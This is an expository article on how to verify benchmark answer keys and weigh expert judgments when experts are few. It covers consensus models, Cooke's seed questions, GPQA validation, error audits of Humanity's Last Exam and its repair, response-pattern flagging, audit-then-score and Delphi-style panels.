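Anthropologists face a similar problem when they interview people about a culture they don't know. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) derived the competence equation for questions with any number of options. If each question has *L* options and two informants match on a share *m* of the questions, the product of their competences is (*Lm* − 1) / (*L* − 1). For true-or-false questions this is 2*m* − 1, as in the three-expert example. With more than three informants there are more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the competences that best fit all the pairs. It then weights each informant's answers by competence to infer the answer key.

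They tested the theory on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with competences calculated from the real answers, and the inferred answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students thought was true. The star was Kirk Douglas.

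Romney and colleagues then picked two strong and two weak students from the 41, and those four recovered 37 of the 40 answers. All three errors were among the ten questions on which the four split two to two.

They also calculated how many informants a study needs. The table shows the number required to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions correctly, each with at least 99% confidence.

| Average competence | Share of questions answered correctly | Informants needed |
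|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 23 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 4 |

A panel of four or five therefore meets this standard only if each member is right about 95% of the time. The figures also hold only if informants err independently, so a panel whose members share training would need more people, or could not reach the standard at any size.

Differences in estimated competence are less certain than they look. *Culture as Consensus* treats each person's competence as fixed, but someone who is right 85% of the time on average will often score anywhere from 74% to 96% on 40 questions. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* warns that many uses of the theory assume differences in the estimates reflect real differences in knowledge.

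The theory was also built to recover what a group believes. In one application, 24 people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and the method assigned each disease an answer with more than 99.99% confidence. Seventeen of the 24 said that polio was not contagious, which is useful information about local beliefs but would be a bad label in a medical test.

### How shared mistakes mislead these methods

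All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of knowledge, so correlated errors damage them more than they damage a simple vote. Suppose A and B learned the same faulty rule from the same teacher. Each is right on only 70% of items, but they agree on 94% because they make mostly the same mistakes. C trained elsewhere, is right on 90% of items, and makes mistakes independently of theirs. C agrees with each of them on only 66% of items.

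| Expert | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 97% |
| B | 70% | 97% |
| C | 90% | 67% |

The method has ranked the experts in the wrong order. When C disagrees with both A and B, the estimates imply a 99.8% chance that C is wrong, but C is right in 78% of those disputes. A majority vote would choose the same wrong answers, but without implying that they were almost certainly right. A cell biologist who reported 46 human chromosomes in 1950 would likewise have received a low accuracy score, because most other experts agreed on the wrong number. The surprisingly popular method is meant to identify correct minority answers by also asking raters to predict one another's answers.

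With three experts, the agreement rates cannot reveal the problem, because three equations with three unknowns fit perfectly. A fourth expert makes a check possible. If all four err independently, the product of competences inferred from agreement between A and B, times the product for C and D, must equal the product for A and C times the product for B and D, since both sides contain the same four competences. Suppose D is like C, right on 90% of items and independent of everyone. The two sides are then 0.56 and 0.10, so the evaluator can tell that the panel has split into camps, but not which camp is right.

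Romney and colleagues recommend a broader version of this check, which tests whether a single underlying factor explains most of the agreement. A single factor did explain most of it when their informants judged which diseases were contagious, but not when they judged whether diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. The check can detect that a panel has split into camps, but not that the whole panel shares a mistake.

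Differences in difficulty between items cause a milder version of the same error. Suppose three experts are always right on the easy half of the items and right 60% of the time on the hard half, with independent mistakes. Their true accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree on 76% of items, which implies an accuracy of 86%. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that the Dawid-Skene method fails to reproduce patterns in real rating data, and proposed a model that allows items to differ. This model has even more numbers to estimate, which is a drawback when only a few experts supply the labels.

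### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Even a few items with trusted answers give an evaluator direct evidence of each expert's accuracy. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, used such *seed questions* as the basis for a method he called the classical model. It deals with uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a valve, and has been most influential in engineering and public health.

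For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think that there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the high one. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these targets with the expert's results on *N* seed questions by calculating

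2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s* / *t*),

where *s* is the share of true answers that fell into an interval and *t* is the target share. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| True answers in each interval, out of 10 | Calibration score |
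|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore added an *information score*, which is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a narrow part of the plausible range. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

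Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weight more than information does. For example, an expert with a calibration score of 0.002 and an information score of 1.15 gets much less weight than one with scores of 0.83 and 0.04, even though the second expert's ranges give very little information.

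The table also shows that the weights are sensitive to small changes in performance. With ten seed questions, one more surprise at each end cuts an expert's calibration score to about an eighth of its previous value.

For ordinary labels, the evaluator can count how many seed items (items with trusted answers) each expert gets right, but there are few items to count here too. If an expert gets 17 of 20 right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 64% to 95%. The seed items also need to be as hard as the other items. In a small field, seed items have often already been published, so an expert may do well on them by remembering the literature.

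### Does weighting by performance help?

Performance weights look good on the seed questions used to calculate them. To test whether they help on new questions, researchers calculate the weights from only some of the seeds, then compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the rest.

In 2008, Robert Clemen tested performance weighting on 14 studies by holding back one seed question at a time. It beat equal weighting in nine, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that the procedure was unfair to performance weighting, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the panel is then scored on that same question.

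In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. If neither method were better, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

But the gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the weighted panels' calibration score was about 75% of the equally weighted panels' score, while their information score was about twice as high. That is a good trade for a risk analyst who needs a usable range. It is weaker support for weighting experts' votes on an answer key, because a label is right or wrong and has no range to narrow. Equal weights are a sensible default for labels unless the seed questions show a large difference between experts.

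### Discrimination and consistency

Without any seed questions, an evaluator can still check whether an expert distinguishes between cases and does so consistently. David Weiss and James Shanteau combined the two in the *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, named partly after the statistician William Cochran, who had suggested a similar ratio in the 1940s:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Each expert scores the same items at least twice. *Discrimination* is the variance of the expert's average scores for each item, multiplied by the number of repeats. *Inconsistency* is the variance of the expert's repeated scores for the same item, averaged over all items.

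Suppose two experts each grade four essays twice on a ten-point scale:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 8, 6 | 9, 9 | 13.3 | 1 | 13.3 |
| Expert B | 4, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 | 7, 7 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

Both experts are equally consistent, so a test-retest figure alone would not separate them. The index favours A, who sees larger differences between the essays, and penalises anyone who gives every essay the same grade.

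The index uses only one expert's scores, so mistakes that colleagues share cannot distort it. But it does not compare those scores with the truth. Someone who graded essays only by length would discriminate well and never change a grade, so their index would be infinite. A low value is therefore a good reason to doubt an expert, but a high value is only weak evidence of accuracy. Values are also comparable only between experts who scored the same items, because a set with larger real differences raises everyone's discrimination.

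### Testing an AI evaluator with challenges

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to assign labels, and a model can answer far more test questions than a busy expert can. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) uses this capacity to test a model judge without reference labels. Its method, the No-Data Algorithm, borrows from cryptographic protocols in which someone proves they know a secret by answering unpredictable challenges.

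The method requires a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that together determine the label. For each item, the model judge must produce a similar item and a label for it. A verifier then randomly checks either whether the new item matches the original on the individual criteria, including the parts of any compound ones, or whether the rubric gives the same overall result for both. A judge that can't determine the original item's label might produce a response that would pass one check, but not both. De Wynter proves that such a judge has a (1/4)^*r* probability of escaping detection over *r* rounds, or about 1.6% for three rounds.

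De Wynter tried this on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and very little labelled data. Four native speakers labelled the answers to check the results. With the intended rubric, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed the challenges on about 87% of items, and its labels were right 76% of the time. With a nearly unrelated rubric, it passed on about 1%, and its labels were right 52% of the time, close to chance. A smaller model that was not proficient in West Frisian passed on about 35% of items with the intended rubric.

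The pass rate thus separated a competent judge from an incompetent one, but it did not estimate accuracy, since GPT-4.1 passed more often than it was right. GPT-4.1 was also the verifier, so a misunderstanding of West Frisian could affect both sides of the test. De Wynter chose the prompts by checking which worked best against known labels for the intended rubric, which an evaluator without labels could not do.

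The proof covers only whether a judge can apply the rubric. As de Wynter acknowledges, the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". If a rubric for translations from Palmyrene gave the wrong meaning for a word, a model judge could pass every challenge and still mark the correct translation wrong.

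## Checking an answer key by blind re-solving and by audit

The methods in the last section need several experts to label the same items, but in many answer keys each answer comes from only one expert, usually the person who wrote the question. To find the wrong answers, an evaluator can use *blind re-solving*, in which another expert answers the question without seeing the key, or an *audit*, in which a reviewer sees the key and looks for reasons to reject it. Audits are usually quicker but give weaker evidence, because people easily accept a plausible answer that comes with a plausible explanation.

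### What a match is worth

Suppose 80% of the answers in a key are right. A second expert solves 70% of the items with a right key. On items with a wrong key, the expert gives the same wrong answer 10% of the time. For 100 items, the results are:

| | Expert matches the key | Expert gives another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key right (80 items) | 56 | 24 |
| Key wrong (20 items) | 2 | 18 |

The key is right on 56 of the 58 matches, so a match raises confidence in it from 80% to about 97%. It is also right on 24 of the 42 mismatches (57%), because this expert gets three in ten sound questions wrong. So even after a mismatch, the key is more likely right than wrong.

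An evaluator who deleted every mismatched item would remove 18 of the 20 items with wrong keys, but also 24 of the 80 with right keys. Those 24 are probably among the hardest questions in the test. It makes more sense to recheck mismatched items than to delete them automatically.

The value of a match depends heavily on how often the expert would match a wrong key:

| Chance of matching a wrong key | Key right after a match | Key right after a mismatch |
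|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 55% |
| 10% | 97% | 57% |
| 25% | 92% | 62% |
| 40% | 88% | 67% |

The second expert is unlikely to match a wrong key when the answer is a long number, because two people are unlikely to get it wrong in the same way. On a question with four options, someone who guesses will match any key 25% of the time. The chance of matching a wrong key can be higher still if the writer and the second expert learned the same misconception. If that chance reached 70%, the expert would match right and wrong keys equally often, and re-solving would be worthless.

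The check is also weaker for very hard questions. If the second expert can solve only 30% of the sound items, a match still raises confidence from 80% to 92%, but a mismatch lowers it only to 76%. Having a third expert solve the question helps. With the original figures and independent mistakes, two matches raise confidence to 99.5% and two mismatches lower it to 31%. In a field with five experts, though, this uses three of them on one question, including its writer.

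### GPQA and its validators

GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, based its quality control on re-solving, which one of its creators describes in a post hosted by NYU. An expert wrote each question, and two other experts in the field, the *validators*, tried to answer it. The writer could revise the question once, after the first validator's feedback. Three non-experts also attempted each question.

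The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The post's rough breakdown is 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 for each expert validation and 20 for each non-expert one, or two hours per question in total. The non-experts actually spent over 35 minutes on average, encouraged by large bonuses for right answers. The whole set cost about $120,000, not counting the author's salary.

Expert validators matched the key on 65% of all the questions collected, but that figure alone does not show how many keys were wrong. If validators match 10% of wrong keys, the 65% could result from 90% of the keys being right and validators solving 71% of the correctly keyed questions, or from 70% of the keys being right and validators solving 89% of those questions.

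The team read all the validators' comments to separate bad questions from validators' mistakes. In 25% of the mismatches, the validator admitted a mistake or described how it had happened. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). The team used the same idea to select the *diamond* subset, the part of GPQA that AI developers mainly use. A question qualified if both validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

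Validators' comments show that they had seen the official answer by the time they explained themselves, so the check was no longer blind at that point. A validator who was unsure may defer to the question's writer, and it is easier to admit a careless slip than to prove that a colleague's answer is wrong.

A validator who admits a mistake may still overlook flaws in the question, as happened with one physics question in the set. The first validator wrote, "I made a careless mistake, indeed", and praised the question, missing two flaws. The second validator pointed out that the question misused a technical term, and it also contained a wrong formula. A physicist later told the post's author that the official answer was still recoverable, so the first validator was right to concede the answer.

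The earlier example can be used to estimate how likely a key is to be right when a validator concedes a mistake after seeing it. The example had 42 mismatches, 24 with right keys and 18 with wrong ones. Suppose validators concede on half of the 24 right keys. If they also concede on 10% of the 18 wrong keys, a key that draws a concession has an 87% chance of being right. If they concede on 30% of the wrong keys, the chance is 69%. Both figures are well below the 97% that follows a blind match, yet the diamond rule accepts a concession in place of one of the two matches.

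An evaluator can reduce this problem by having validators record their reasoning and confidence before they see the key. To measure how readily validators defer to the key, the evaluator can also warn them that some of the displayed answers are wrong, show them a deliberately wrong answer on a few items, and count how often they accept it.

Even two blind matches per question would not guarantee that every answer in the diamond subset is correct, because a validator can reach the official answer for the wrong reason. The NYU post puts the share of objectively correct questions in the subset between 74% and 100%. Its author suspects that false matches are rare, but had not measured how often they occur and saw no way to do so except by having writers and validators talk through every question.

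### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

The Humanity's Last Exam organisers put less effort into verifying each answer, and they required that AI models fail the questions. Contributors tested each question on several leading models before submitting it. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000, and the organisers released 2,500 as the public test.

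Human reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* scored the questions against a rubric and helped contributors improve them. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best for inclusion. But reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Five minutes will often be too short to work out the answer to a question meant to defeat the best AI systems. The organisers knew this, and after the release they offered rewards for reports of errors.

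Accepting only questions that models failed made thorough checking more important, because this filter lets through nearly every question with a wrong key. A model that answers such a question correctly doesn't match the key, so its answer counts as a failure.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and match none of the 50 wrong keys, removing the questions they match leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 50/240, or 21%.

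In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong and models solve a share *s* of the sound questions, the error rate among the survivors is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

With 5% wrong keys at the start, better models leave a worse test:

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong keys among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The formula assumes that models never match a wrong key. If they make some of the same mistakes as the writers, they will match some wrong keys, and the filter will remove those questions. If models matched 40% of the wrong keys, the rate in the example would be 14% instead of 21%.

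A few wrong keys among attempts can become a much larger share of the questions that pass the filter. About 19% of attempts passed the exam's filter. If 3% of attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the submissions that reached reviewers would have been wrong. This is a rough estimate, since contributors could try several versions of a question and reviewers later rejected most submissions. Rewording a question until every model fails also gives the contributor more chances to introduce a mistake.

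An evaluator can still use a difficulty filter, but needs to check the answer key both before and after applying it. A key that was 95% correct before filtering may be only 79% correct on the questions that remain, which is about as accurate as the key was at the start of the blind re-solving example.

### Why estimates of the exam's error rate differ

Before the release, the organisers hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of questions in full. Organisers, auditors and question writers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The first sample of 200 questions revealed common problems, such as open-ended wording and answers that depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised similar questions, then audited another 200 and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public test. For a sample of 200, the 95% interval is about 11% to 21%.

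FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, got a higher figure for chemistry and biology. It judged, based on published research, that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and combined an AI literature agent with independent specialists. They found support for about half of the answers, and the verdict on the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

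One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable once opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant American standard as applying that limit to vials but not to ampules, whose contents staff should use immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a slide presentation that could mislead readers into applying the one-hour limit to ampules. A second expert or an AI search tool that relied on those slides would match the official answer.

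Another official answer was that adult snakeflies have been recorded eating nectar. FutureHouse objected because it couldn't find good sources for this. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a source that contradicts the key, because the search may have missed the paper that records the observation. The organisers report that in several of their own reviews, only one person knew of an essential source, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions also rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm.

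The organisers later ran their own targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers and letting each question's author respond. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted every question to which at least one expert objected.

To see how much the counting rule matters, suppose 15% of the keys are wrong, and each reviewer independently rejects 80% of the wrong keys and 10% of the right ones.

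| Rule for flagging an item | Items flagged | Wrong keys caught | Flagged items whose key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 20.5% | 80% | 59% |
| At least one of three objects | 37.9% | 99% | 39% |
| At least two of three object | 15.8% | 90% | 85% |
| All three object | 7.8% | 51% | 99% |

The reported error rate for the same key could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 38%. A published rate means little without the number of reviewers and the rule for combining their verdicts. One objection should be enough to flag an item for a second look. To estimate how many answers in the key are wrong, the evaluator also needs to know how often reviewers object to correct answers, and measuring that requires some items with trusted answers.

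The organisers' 18% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than the 25%. Letting authors respond can save correct answers that reviewers didn't understand. But authors also have the most reason to defend their answers, and may persuade reviewers who know less about the subject, as most reviewers do in a narrow field.

### Repairing the key

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen AI group, tried to check all 2,500 questions. They divided each item into the question, the final answer and the rationale, so that reviewers could record which part was wrong.

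In the first stage, outside specialists judged each part of each item. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then weighed both sets of evidence and accepted an item only if they found no problem with the question or the answer. They accepted 668 items, or 27% of the exam, unchanged.

In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed corrections to items that looked repairable. They worked through the question, the solution and the answer in that order, and tried to keep what each item was meant to test. AI models suggested further repairs, and internal experts chose or assembled a final version. They repaired 1,143 items and left the other 689 uncertain.

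Some corrections are easy to confirm. For a question in algebraic geometry, the team worked out small cases, found that the official formula gave the wrong values, and replaced it with *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Anyone who can do the calculation can check the correction without trusting the team's judgement.

The repairs covered 1,143 items, or 46% of the exam, but not all of them corrected a wrong answer. Some items needed only a better rationale, which doesn't affect scores, and many defects in the questions were errors of notation. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and separately on those where the question or answer had changed. The changes in score are a better guide than the repair count to how many repairs mattered.

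| Model | All text-only questions, before | After | Changed questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only set. The same calculation gives about 26% for five of the seven models in the results and 24% and 29% for the other two. So the team seems to have changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the items. All seven models gained 8 to 12 points, and none overtook another, so the original errors affected the scores much more than the ranking.

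The 689 uncertain items matter most where experts are scarce. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought reviewers could reliably settle what was correct. Among all the items that failed the first stage, reviewers marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. Each unresolved item carries a note of the expertise needed to settle it. Such a note would be useful for a translation from Palmyrene, but the evaluator would still have to find someone who can read the language.

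### When AI models help to check the key

AI models can solve every question several times at little cost, which a small group of experts cannot do. But if the same kind of model helps check the key and is then tested against it, the key may shift towards the models' answers.

This can happen even when experts make every final decision. Suppose the models agree with one another but not with the key on 100 questions, and that the models are right on 70 of these and the key on the other 30. Reviewers adopt the models' answer on all 70, but also on 10 of the 30, because it is fluent and several models gave it. The number of wrong answers in the key falls from 70 to 10, but the models' score on these questions rises from 0 to 80%, when it should be 70%. Later audits that use similar models will not find the 10 new errors, since the key now matches those models' answers.

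Models can also miss existing errors in the answer key. If a model makes the same mistake as the question's writer, its answer matches the key and seems to confirm it. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect because their mistakes are correlated, as the studies of model judges in the first section found.

One repair in *HLE-Verified* shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from this kind of drift. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the drafts should be accepted if both models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers differently when drafting and when checking. *HLE-Verified* changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. But the original answer describes what can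 happen on real hardware, and the exam's organisers deliberately included questions based on hands-on experience. The right answer depends on whether the question is about the algorithm or a running program.

Zhai and colleagues treat the models' answers as a reason for experts to look again, and they don't count agreement among models as proof. That is a sensible safeguard, but their appendix also includes a prompt that makes a model the "final adjudicator" between proposed repairs, a role the main text gives to experts. The large score gains are consistent with correcting real errors, but moving the key towards the models' answers would also raise scores, so we can't tell from the gains how many of the repairs were right.

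A fairer test would give a sample of the changed items to experts who had seen neither the old key nor the models' answers. If their answers matched the repaired key far more often than the original, that would be evidence for the repairs that did not come from the models. An evaluator could also keep one company's models out of the checking and see whether their scores rise less than the other models' scores under the repaired key. Equal gains would be only weak reassurance, because the excluded models might make the same mistakes as the models that did the checking.

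### Using response patterns to choose what to audit

With few experts, an evaluator can't re-solve every question and needs a way to pick out the suspicious ones. One approach uses only the record of which models matched the key on which questions. On a sound question, models that score well on the rest of the test should usually do better than models that score badly on it. If the strong models fail a question and the weak ones succeed, the key may be wrong.

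| Model | Score on the rest of the test | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | wrong |
| B | 80% | right | wrong |
| C | 60% | wrong | right |
| D | 40% | wrong | right |

With right answers counted as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the correlation between the scores and the results is 0.91 for question 1 and −0.91 for question 2, so an expert should look at question 2 first.

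Stanford AI Lab describes a system that uses this correlation together with two measures of whether models that get one question right tend to get others right. If the test measures a single ability, and models' results on different questions are otherwise independent, none of these correlations should be negative. The system flags questions with negative correlations. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed.

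For comparison, reviewers had already found 88 flawed questions among 997 in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so about 9% of a random selection from it would be flawed. A list in which 84% of the questions are flawed would save experts a great deal of time. But 84% was the highest figure among the nine benchmarks, and it doesn't measure how many flawed questions were missed. On GSM8K, each measure's list had many flawed questions near the top and few further down, and different measures identified different flawed questions.

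The Stanford system can also have a model read each question, key and set of responses before an expert does. In a trial on 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions the model called invalid really were. About 93% of the invalid questions had grading faults, such as a program that rejected "$4.00" because the key was "4". Finding such faults doesn't take rare expertise, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would find wrong answers in a specialist field.

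Many flagged items still needed an expert to explain them. A Thai speaker who reviewed a set of Thai exam questions found that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three, which made some keys wrong. The reviewer also found questions that depended on cultural norms and had no single correct answer.

Response patterns are least useful for the questions that a difficulty filter selects. If every model fails a question, its results don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The same is true if every model makes the same mistake as the answer key. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests an unusual skill. For example, a model trained on ancient languages might translate Palmyrene correctly but do badly on the rest of a science test. A suspicious pattern can be reason enough to have an expert check a question, but not to remove it.

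Low confidence among models may also help identify faulty items. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence on those items rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, while average confidence across the whole test barely changed. Low confidence is a less promising signal of wrong keys on clearly worded questions, since an error in the key wouldn't lower the confidence of a model that isn't shown it.

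### Letting challenges revise the key

Evaluators can also use a system's disagreements with the key to direct the audit. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes this procedure, called *audit-then-score*, for an evaluation of AI fact-checkers. The fact-checkers have to decide whether the scientific literature supports the claims in AI-written research reports. The procedure has four steps:

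1. Experts label each claim and record their reasons.
2. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with a label, it must supply evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares the argument with the original reasons. If the challenge is stronger, the auditor changes the label.
4. Only then does the evaluator score the fact-checker against the revised key.

Amazon recruited specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in their own fields, and mixed in some claims with known answers. Working alone, the specialists were right on only 60.8% of those. After four rounds of audit-then-score, the labels on the same claims were 90.9% accurate. Amazon attributes much of the gain to the change of task, since an expert working from scratch must find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

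Because the correct answers were known, this is stronger evidence than a rise in agreement would be. Experts who were merely giving in to a persuasive machine would not have become so much more accurate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gain, because the auditors had both new evidence and more chances to consider each claim. Some of the gain might have come from the extra time.

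A simplified calculation shows how the procedure saves expert time and where it can fail. If 100 yes-or-no claims have 61 right labels and 39 wrong ones, a fact-checker that is right 83% of the time, independently of the labels, will dispute about 32 of the wrong labels and 10 of the right ones. The auditor then reviews about 42 cases instead of 100. If the auditor decides every case correctly, about 93% of the labels will be right. If the auditor always sides with the fact-checker, only 83% will be right, and the fact-checker will get a perfect score when graded against them.

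Amazon's fact-checker scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, compared with 69.1% for an earlier research system and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. Amazon's had also challenged the answer key, which may have given it an advantage. An evaluator could make such comparisons fair by letting every system challenge the key before scoring any of them.

Even a perfect auditor would miss about seven wrong labels in the simplified example, because the fact-checker makes the same mistakes and never disputes them. There would be more of these shared mistakes if experts and AI systems learned from the same sources. The evaluator can look for them by adding a random sample of undisputed labels to the audit, without telling the auditor which labels were disputed. If auditors correctly check 20 undisputed labels and find no errors, the error rate among all undisputed labels could still be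 as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 labels and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

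## Structured discussion among experts

Amazon's auditors weighed an expert's recorded reasons against a challenger's. Experts can also exchange reasons and then revise their own labels. This helps most when one expert knows something the others don't, as when only one reviewer of a Humanity's Last Exam question knew of an essential source. Colleagues who had never read the source would outvote that reviewer, but in a discussion the reviewer could show it to them. Discussion can also reveal that an expert misread the question.

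Discussion makes experts' judgments less independent, which can make their majority less accurate. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they meet, the first states an answer, and each of the others adopts it on a random half of the items, the majority is right only 82.4% of the time. All three then agree on 72% of items instead of 52%, so anyone who measures only agreement would think the meeting had helped. But all three are also wrong together on 7.2% of items, nine times as many as before.

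Structured methods are designed to keep the benefit of discussion while limiting the damage it can do. In most of them, each expert records a judgement before hearing anyone else's and revises it privately afterwards.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that advised the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described it in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They had asked seven experts, four of them economists, to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The method has four steps:

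1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and explains the answer. The experts don't meet, and only the coordinator knows who wrote what.
2. The coordinator sends selected information back to everyone. In the bomb study, this was mainly data that an expert had asked for and considerations that an expert had raised, without names. Later studies usually send the median answer and the range of the middle half, and ask people outside that range for their reasons.
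3. Each expert answers again and is free to keep the old answer.
4. The coordinator repeats the second and third steps until a stopping rule ends the process, and then takes the median of the final answers.

Dalkey and Helmer used five questionnaires, about a week apart. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the true number, so the study could not show whether the experts had converged on the right answer. Dalkey and Helmer also acknowledged that they had probably led the experts to some extent by choosing which information to pass on.

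A coordinator can fix the number of rounds in advance or stop when answers barely change from one round to the next. Continuing until the panel reaches some level of agreement is riskier, because dissenters may give in just to finish.

Answers can also converge without the group learning anything. Suppose five experts estimate 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000, and each then moves halfway to the median. The new estimates are 200, 250, 300, 350 and 650. The range has halved, but the median is still 300, so it is no more accurate. The median improves only if experts who know less move further than those who know more.

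For an answer key, the coordinator would circulate the proposed answers and the reasons for them. The coordinator would probably do better to hold back the vote count at first, because a dissenter who sees a four-to-one split learns that the others disagree, but not why. Forecasting researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright found some support for this in a 1996 experiment. People who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who saw only summary figures, but their changes tended to be improvements.

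### Meetings, averages and a third opinion

Delphi keeps experts apart throughout. Other methods let them talk, and they differ in how they turn the result into a label.

| Method | What the experts exchange | How the label is set |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | written, anonymous answers and reasons | median of the last round |
| RAND/UCLA | private ratings, then a chaired meeting | median rating, unless the panel is split |
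| IDEA | private estimates, then open discussion | average of new private estimates |
| Adjudication | two labels and the reasons for them | decision of a third expert |

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the *RAND/UCLA appropriateness method* in the 1980s to decide when a medical procedure is worth its risks. A panel, typically of nine clinicians, receives a review of the evidence and a long list of patient scenarios. Each member privately rates each scenario from 1 (the risks clearly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits clearly outweigh the risks). The panel then meets, and members see the spread of ratings and where their own fell. They discuss the scenarios and rate them again privately.

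The procedure counts as appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, unless the panel is split. Under one common rule, a nine-member panel is split if at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 have a median of 7, but the scenario counts as uncertain because the panel is split. An answer key could use the same rule and omit or mark items on which the experts remain split, instead of recording the answer of a bare majority.

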